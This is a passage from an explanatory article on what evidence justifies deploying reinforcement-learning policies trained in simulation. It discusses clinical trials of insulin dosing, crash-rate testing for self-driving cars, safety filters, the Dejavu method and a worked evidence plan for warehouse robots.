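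Then 16 patients received insulin under the system. Their average daily glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 millimoles per litre, and none had severe hypoglycaemia (dangerously low glucose) or high glucose with ketosis.

This small trial is more informative about deployment than the sepsis studies with thousands of records, because its patients were treated on a learned policy's advice. But it had no control group. The patients' glucose would probably also have fallen with regular hospital meals, close monitoring and almost any sensible adjustment of insulin, so the trial doesn't show how much of the fall was due to the policy. None of the sixteen patients had a severe episode, but with so few patients the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the true rate is 17 per cent. The researchers call the results preliminary and ask for larger trials.

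Work on human patients has continued. Kalimouttou and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Jafar and others that reports both simulated and clinical results for people who inject insulin several times a day.

### Learning on people through their phones

Health apps come closest to the safe exploration that Safety Gym was meant to study. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems that decide during daily life whether to send somebody a prompt, using information such as heart rate or reported stress. The algorithm adjusts its later decisions according to how the person responds. The survey cites five papers from 2024 and 2025 on clinical trials in which this approach showed promise. One of the trials, REINFORCE, personalised messages about taking medication.

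Exploration still annoys people when prompts are badly timed, and the algorithm can learn nothing more from someone who deletes the app. The algorithm also makes only a few decisions per person per day, so it can't train for the millions of steps that a simulated robot gets.

These trials avoid much of what makes the sepsis records hard to use. The algorithm chooses at random with probabilities that it can record, so researchers don't have to estimate the denominator in the importance-sampling formula. Because the final choice is random, unrecorded impressions of the patient can't influence it. If the app always sends a prompt with a probability between 20 and 80 per cent, the importance weight for a single decision cannot exceed 5. When the response comes soon after the prompt, researchers can evaluate each decision separately instead of multiplying ratios over a whole treatment.

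Good results may still not carry over to the next group of users. Gazi and colleagues point out that people differ and phones, sensors and habits change within a few years, so an algorithm may need redesigning between deployments. This is a problem of external validity, even though the first test took place entirely in the real world.

### How far the predicted benefits held up

| Policy | Evidence before any use on patients | Treatment on its advice | Result on patients |
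|---|---|---|---|
| AI Clinician | Estimated value 84.5, doctors 56.9 | None reported | Unknown |
| Vasopressin timing | Odds ratio for death 0.81 | No | Unknown |
| RL-DITR insulin dosing | Average dose error 1.10 units | Yes, 16 patients | Glucose down 23%, no severe episodes, no control group |
| Health-app prompts | Varies, and the algorithm keeps learning in use | Yes, in several trials | Promising, at low stakes |

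For insulin, the dose error hardly changed between development and the comparison with doctors, which is encouraging. But that error measures how well the system chose doses, and checking a prediction of patients' glucose would better test the simulated benefit. For sepsis, nobody has compared a predicted death rate with a real one. Ten runs on a Go1 robot were enough to show that some policies were unsafe, but no published test of the sepsis policies on patients is even that large.

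## What evidence would justify deploying a policy trained in simulation?

An operator has to combine several kinds of evidence, so that one kind tests the assumptions behind another. Direct trials can only rule out harms that happen fairly often, and the methods for assessing rarer harms depend on a model of the real system or on its conditions staying the same.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it assumes |
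|---|---|---|
| Direct trials | An upper limit on one policy's violation rate | The trials are independent and resemble deployment |
| Accelerated testing | The rate of rare accidents in a simulated environment | The simulation makes dangerous situations as common as they really are |
| Formal verification | Bounds that hold for every input in a range | The real sensors and machine stay within the modelled range |
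| Safety filter | That commands obey a rule, whatever the policy does | The filter's own model and sensors are right |
| Data from the current controller | An upper limit on a new policy's average cost before it runs | The current policy is safe, the new one is similar, and conditions don't change |
| Staged release | Early warning while few machines are at risk | Problems appear at small scale and someone acts on them |

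### How many trials rare harms need

An operator needs 299 consecutive trials without a violation to be 95 per cent confident that a policy's violation rate is below 1 per cent. Policies that meet this limit often fail the test. A policy with a true rate of 0.5 per cent has only a 22 per cent chance of passing, and one with a rate of 0.1 per cent has a 74 per cent chance.

A longer test can allow some violations. At most one violation in 473 trials, or at most two in 628, supports the same conclusion, but the team has to choose the test beforehand. If it plans 299 trials but extends the test to 473 after seeing one violation, a policy with a true violation rate of 1 per cent has a 7.6 per cent chance of passing instead of 5 per cent.

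Road deaths are far rarer than this, at 1.09 per 100 million miles driven in the United States in 2013. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculated that self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that their rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring a rate of that size to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

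Google had 55 test cars at the time. A fleet of 2,500 could drive the 275 million miles in six months, but a company with that many cars on the road has usually deployed them already. Measuring the cars' safety also takes more miles as they become safer.

Crashes are common enough to test for. On a mailing list for safety engineers, Peter Bishop estimated from the same report's graph that a million miles would be enough, which 100 cars could cover by driving 10,000 miles each. A million miles on dry suburban roads would not be enough, because, as Thomas (2016) added in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, the estimate holds only under "the same range and frequency of conditions" as human drivers face.

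### Making rare accidents happen more often

A tester can save most of those miles by making dangerous situations common and then correcting for it. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, did this with simulated traffic. The other cars mostly drive as people do in recorded data, but at selected moments one of them makes a hostile move, such as cutting in. The estimated crash rate is

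$$\hat{P}(\text{crash}) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[\text{crash}_i]\,\frac{P(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

where $x_i$ is everything the other cars do in test $i$, $P$ is its probability in normal traffic, and $q$ is its probability in the hostile traffic. Suppose drivers cut in at a certain moment once in 10,000 times, and the tester makes it happen half the time. A crash that follows counts as 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002 of a crash.

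This is importance sampling again, but conditions are better than in medicine because the tester knows both probabilities and can choose $q$ to keep the estimate stable. Feng and colleagues trained the hostile cars by reinforcement learning. In a simpler task, where the cars only had to cause crashes, ordinary training failed because almost all driving is uneventful. Training worked once they discarded the 99.3 per cent of time steps that contained no danger.

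In one highway simulation, the tested car crashed about once in 6 million short drives through normal traffic and once in 300 through hostile traffic. Estimating the normal crash rate to within 30 per cent took 91,000 tests with hostile traffic, instead of the 190 million needed with normal traffic. The researchers then put a real car on two test tracks, surrounded by virtual traffic. This took 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, while normal traffic would have required more than 20 million on each. The track tests are especially relevant to transfer because the car's brakes, steering and computing delays were real.

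The other drivers, however, were simulated. Feng and colleagues call their estimate unbiased, meaning that on average it equals the crash rate in their normal simulated traffic. If real drivers cut in twice as often as the simulated ones, the estimate for that kind of crash will be half what it should be, no matter how many tests are run. The simulation included other vehicles and the shape of the road, but not weather.

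Later papers raise the same concern. *Evaluation as Evolution* (2026) notes that rare-event methods commonly use simplified models, which can make the simulation less realistic. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) lists biases in how simulated road users behave, how they move and how often situations occur. Many ordinary driving benchmarks are worse because they don't try to match how often situations occur in real traffic. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) criticises the CARLA Leaderboard, a well-known ranking based on simulated driving, for counting failures that were not the tested car's fault and missing some types of real accident. The leaderboard can therefore pass unsafe systems and fail safe ones.

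*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from the same team as the 2023 method, recommends combining that method with something like a driving test. A car would first drive through set scenarios of varying difficulty, and testers would then estimate its crash rate in simulated traffic. The paper cites a finding that over 90 per cent of self-driving crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand, so testing only unusual cases would miss the conditions in which most crashes happen.

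In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), the car attempts each case three times and fails the case if it collides in any attempt. A car that collides in 10 per cent of attempts at a case would still pass it 73 per cent of the time. Passing one case is therefore weak evidence of safety, and the test relies on having many cases.

### What a proof about a neural network covers

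Formal verification can cover every situation in a range, whereas trials sample only a few. He et al. applied a method called reachability analysis to their navigation policy. The software feeds the network a range of sensor readings, such as every distance between 0.99 and 1.01, rather than a single set. It then calculates, layer by layer, a range certain to contain the output. For example, if a tiny network sets speed by multiplying the distance by 0.4 and subtracting 0.1, the output for those distances lies between 0.296 and 0.304.

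This result transfers perfectly from simulation to a robot, because the network is the same in both. But it concerns only the commands, and whether a command is safe depends on how the robot moves. A full proof has to follow the robot as well:

$$S_{t+1} = \{\, f(s, a, w) \;:\; s \in S_t,\; a \in A(s),\; w \in W \,\}$$

$S_t$ is the set of all states the robot could be in at step $t$, given the commands the network could give in each state, a model of the robot's motion, and a range $W$ of disturbances, such as different floors. If no $S_t$ touches an obstacle, the robot is safe on every floor in $W$. A proof for friction coefficients between 0.6 and 1.0 does not cover a floor at 0.5. Widening $W$ covers more floors but also enlarges the sets $S_t$, which grow at every step. If one touches an obstacle, the proof fails, even if the robot would have been safe.

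He and colleagues did not attempt this. They checked nine commands one step ahead, and state that this is "not a formal proof of closed-loop safety". Even this limited analysis took about 2.5 seconds per state on a server, and they had to keep the network very small, with layers of 26 units. On the real Jackal, collisions rose almost fivefold, although the calculated range of speeds, which reflects how predictable the network is, barely changed, from 0.019 to 0.020 metres per second.

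### What a safety filter guarantees

A filter makes it less important to trust the policy. For a cart that must not run into people, it could allow a speed $v$ only if

$$v\,t_d + \frac{v^2}{2b} \le d$$

where $t_d$ is the delay before the brakes act, $b$ is the braking deceleration and $d$ is the distance to the nearest person. The policy can be badly trained or faulty, and the cart will still stop in time if these three values are right and the person stands still. The engineer then needs evidence about a brake, a delay and a sensor, which is much easier to get than evidence about a neural network in every possible situation.

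Suppose the filter assumes a delay of 0.2 seconds and braking at 2 metres per second squared. With a person 1.5 metres away, it allows a speed of 2 metres per second, because the cart should stop in 1.4 metres. If worn brakes manage only 1.2 metres per second squared, the cart needs 2.07 metres and hits the person, even though the filter approved every command. Filters of this kind typically need a known model of the system or a hand-made safety rule, as He and colleagues point out. The H1 humanoid's filter was perfect in simulation but failed because of forces it could not measure.

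The filter also takes time to run. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) warn in *Vision-Language-Action Safety* that a correct safety decision can come too late to be useful.

A filter also needs a safe action to fall back on. Stopping usually works for a warehouse cart, but not for a drone in flight. Liu and colleagues note that braking hard to avoid one car can cause a collision with the car behind.

The failure rates of the policy and the filter can be multiplied only if their failures are independent. In that case, if the policy gives a dangerous command once in 1,000 hours and the filter misses one in 1,000 of those commands, the combination fails once in a million hours. But if both use the same camera, a dirty lens that hides a person from the policy also hides the person from the filter.

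### Testing a new policy on the old policy's data

Often a working controller is already in service. Tangri and Calliess published a method in November 2026, called Dejavu, that uses its data to decide whether a new policy may replace it. The new policy never acts on the real system until it has passed. The method works as follows:

1. It trains the new policy in simulation, starting from the current one and penalising large departures from it. Then it freezes the new policy.
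2. It records episodes of the current policy in service and re-weights their costs to estimate what the new policy would have incurred:

$$X = \sum_{t<H} \gamma^t \, \min(\rho_t, \rho_{\max})\, c_t, \qquad \rho_t = \prod_{i \le t}\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_i \mid s_i)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_i \mid s_i)}$$

Here $H$ is the episode length. Each cost is multiplied only by the ratios up to its own step, and a cap of $\rho_{\max}$ (about 2.7 in the experiments) prevents any single episode from dominating the estimate.

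3. It calculates an upper bound on the new policy's average cost that is valid at every sample size. The calculation imagines a gambler who starts with 1 unit and bets that the average is below some value $m$. After each episode, the gambler's money is multiplied by $1 + \lambda(m - Y)$, where $Y$ is $X$ rescaled to lie between 0 and 1 and $\lambda$ is the size of the bet. If the true average is $m$ or more, the chance that the money ever reaches 20 units is at most 5 per cent. So if it does reach 20, the team can reject $m$, and it can check after every batch without the penalty for carrying on that affects ordinary tests.
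4. It deploys the new policy once the upper bound, plus an allowance for costs after the recorded part of the episode, is within the cost limit. If the data budget runs out first, or success looks too unlikely, the old policy stays.
5. It divides the permitted error among all future updates. In the experiments this was 7.5 per cent. Candidates to replace the first policy share half of it, candidates to replace the second share a sixth, then a twelfth, and so on. These fractions add up to 1 even if the updates never end. A candidate that passes also hands its share on to the next round.

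This limits the chance of ever deploying an unsafe policy to 10 per cent, including a 2.5 per cent chance that the first policy was unsafe. The guarantee holds even with a bad simulator, but the candidates it produces will take more data to approve or never pass.

The amount of data needed to show that a policy meets its cost limit depends heavily on how far below the limit its cost is. When the noise in the costs dominates, halving that margin quadruples the data needed. With a limit of 25, a policy with a cost of 24.9 could need 2,500 times as many episodes as one with a cost of 20. The policies that do best on benchmarks finish right at the limit, so they are the hardest to approve.

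All three experiments used simulators for "production" as well as for training:

| Task | What changed in "production" | Cost limit | Production steps used | Share of weight kept under the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, a runner with a speed limit | Stronger motors, less damping | 5 | 9.57 million | 0.80 |
| PointGoal | The same, and each command one step late | 8 | 8.65 million | 0.92 |
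| IcyLake, a 4 by 4 grid | Moves succeed 30 to 40% of the time, not 50% | 1.4 | 0.80 million | 0.98 |

Over 20 seeds per task, Dejavu stayed within its permitted error. Constrained Policy Optimization, trained directly in production, earned more reward but often deployed policies that exceeded the limit. An older testing method was safe but hardly improved on the first policy. SPiDR was also safe but earned less reward than Dejavu. Officially it used no production data, but that count excludes the production trials Tangri and Calliess used to tune its penalty.

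The guarantee assumes that the weights never exceed the cap. If that were true, every figure in the last column of the table would be 1. On HalfCheetah the cap removed a fifth of the weight, which can only make the new policy look safer than it is. The held-out tests suggest that this did little harm, but the proof doesn't cover these runs.

Other assumptions would be harder to meet outside a simulator. Episodes must be independent, with the same starting conditions and physics throughout. Tangri and Calliess acknowledge that many real systems run without resets and change over time. The current controller must also vary its actions at random, or the ratios are undefined. Many conventional controllers always respond to the same situation in the same way. At 20 steps a second, one robot would take about five days to collect the PointGoal data, and a slow system such as BCOOLER would need decades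 to collect the same number of steps.

Dejavu limits an average cost, which equals the accident rate if an operator sets the cost to 1 for a trip with an accident and 0 for any other. Ignoring discounting, the method's formula then requires at least about 1,600 accident-free trips by the old policy to show that the new one has accidents on fewer than 1 per cent of trips. That is over five times the 299 trials needed to test the new policy directly, because the new policy may make some sequences of events 2.7 times as likely as before. But the old policy is making those trips anyway, so collecting the data adds no risk.

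### Releasing in stages

The first weeks of service are also a test, however good the earlier evidence. Kalra and Paddock recommended regulations designed to change as evidence accumulates, and Li and colleagues list safety across fleets of robots among the directions for future research. Starting with a few robots limits how quickly a fault can injure people. If a policy has a fault that injures someone once every 10,000 hours of operation on average, 500 robots working 20 hours a day would cause one injury a day, while five robots would cause one every 100 days.

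For the same reason, a first month without an injury is weak evidence of safety. Five robots with this fault have a 74 per cent chance of getting through 30 days without one. Monitoring has to track more frequent events, such as emergency stops or near misses. If there are 1,000 near misses for every injury, the five robots will have about ten a day, and operators can see a rise within a week. But the ratio may differ between policies, and some faults appear only when many robots interact, as with Alibaba's competing bidding policies.

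### An evidence plan for a warehouse robot

Suppose a warehouse wants to replace the controller of its carts, which travel at up to 2 metres per second in aisles that they share with staff. The managers will accept scraped shelves in up to 1 per cent of trips, but contact with a person no more than once in a million hours. (All the measurements and targets are invented.) The plan could go as follows:

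1. **Choose algorithms.** The team uses published benchmark results to pick three methods that kept close to their cost limits on many tasks, and ignores small differences in reward. It retrains each one, with ten seeds, in a simulator of its own cart. This is the only step where a benchmark score enters. It saves time, but the policies it describes are different networks that controlled different machines.
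2. **Test in altered simulators.** The team changes the friction, load and delays beyond the training range and keeps a policy that scrapes shelves in about 0.1 per cent of trips. A policy at 0.9 per cent would meet the managers' limit but would almost certainly fail step 5.
3. **Build and test the filter.** Engineers measure braking with a full load on the dustiest floor and get 1.5 metres per second squared, so they set the filter to assume 1.2. With a delay of 0.25 seconds, a cart at full speed needs 2.17 metres of clear space. They then push a dummy into the cart's path 299 times. If it never makes contact, the filter fails in fewer than 1 per cent of such cases.
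4. **Use the current controller's records.** If that controller varies its actions, the team re-weights at least 1,600 trips to check the scrape rate before the new policy moves a real cart. If it doesn't, the team skips this step and runs the first trials more slowly.
5. **Run direct trials.** The cart makes 299 trips in the real aisles at night, with staff kept out and with a mixture of floors, loads and battery levels. There must be no scrapes.
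6. **Release in stages.** Five carts start work alongside staff, then 20, then all of them. The team sets a rate of emergency stops beforehand at which it will return to the old controller, and measures the brakes every month.

The plan doesn't yet meet the target for people. If someone steps in front of a cart once every 100 hours, a filter that fails in up to 1 per cent of cases could allow one contact every 10,000 hours, which is 100 times the target rate. The team could run about 30,000 tests with a dummy. More realistically, it could add a second safeguard with its own sensor and connection to the brakes, test it in the same way, and check that dust, glare or a power cut can't disable both. Or it could slow the carts near people enough that a collision wouldn't injure anyone. A benchmark score can't replace any of these measures, because none of the suites includes this cart's brakes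 or the people in its aisles.

The team returns to step 2 if it retrains the policy. The braking measurements remain valid, and so do the dummy tests if they included the worst commands a policy could give.
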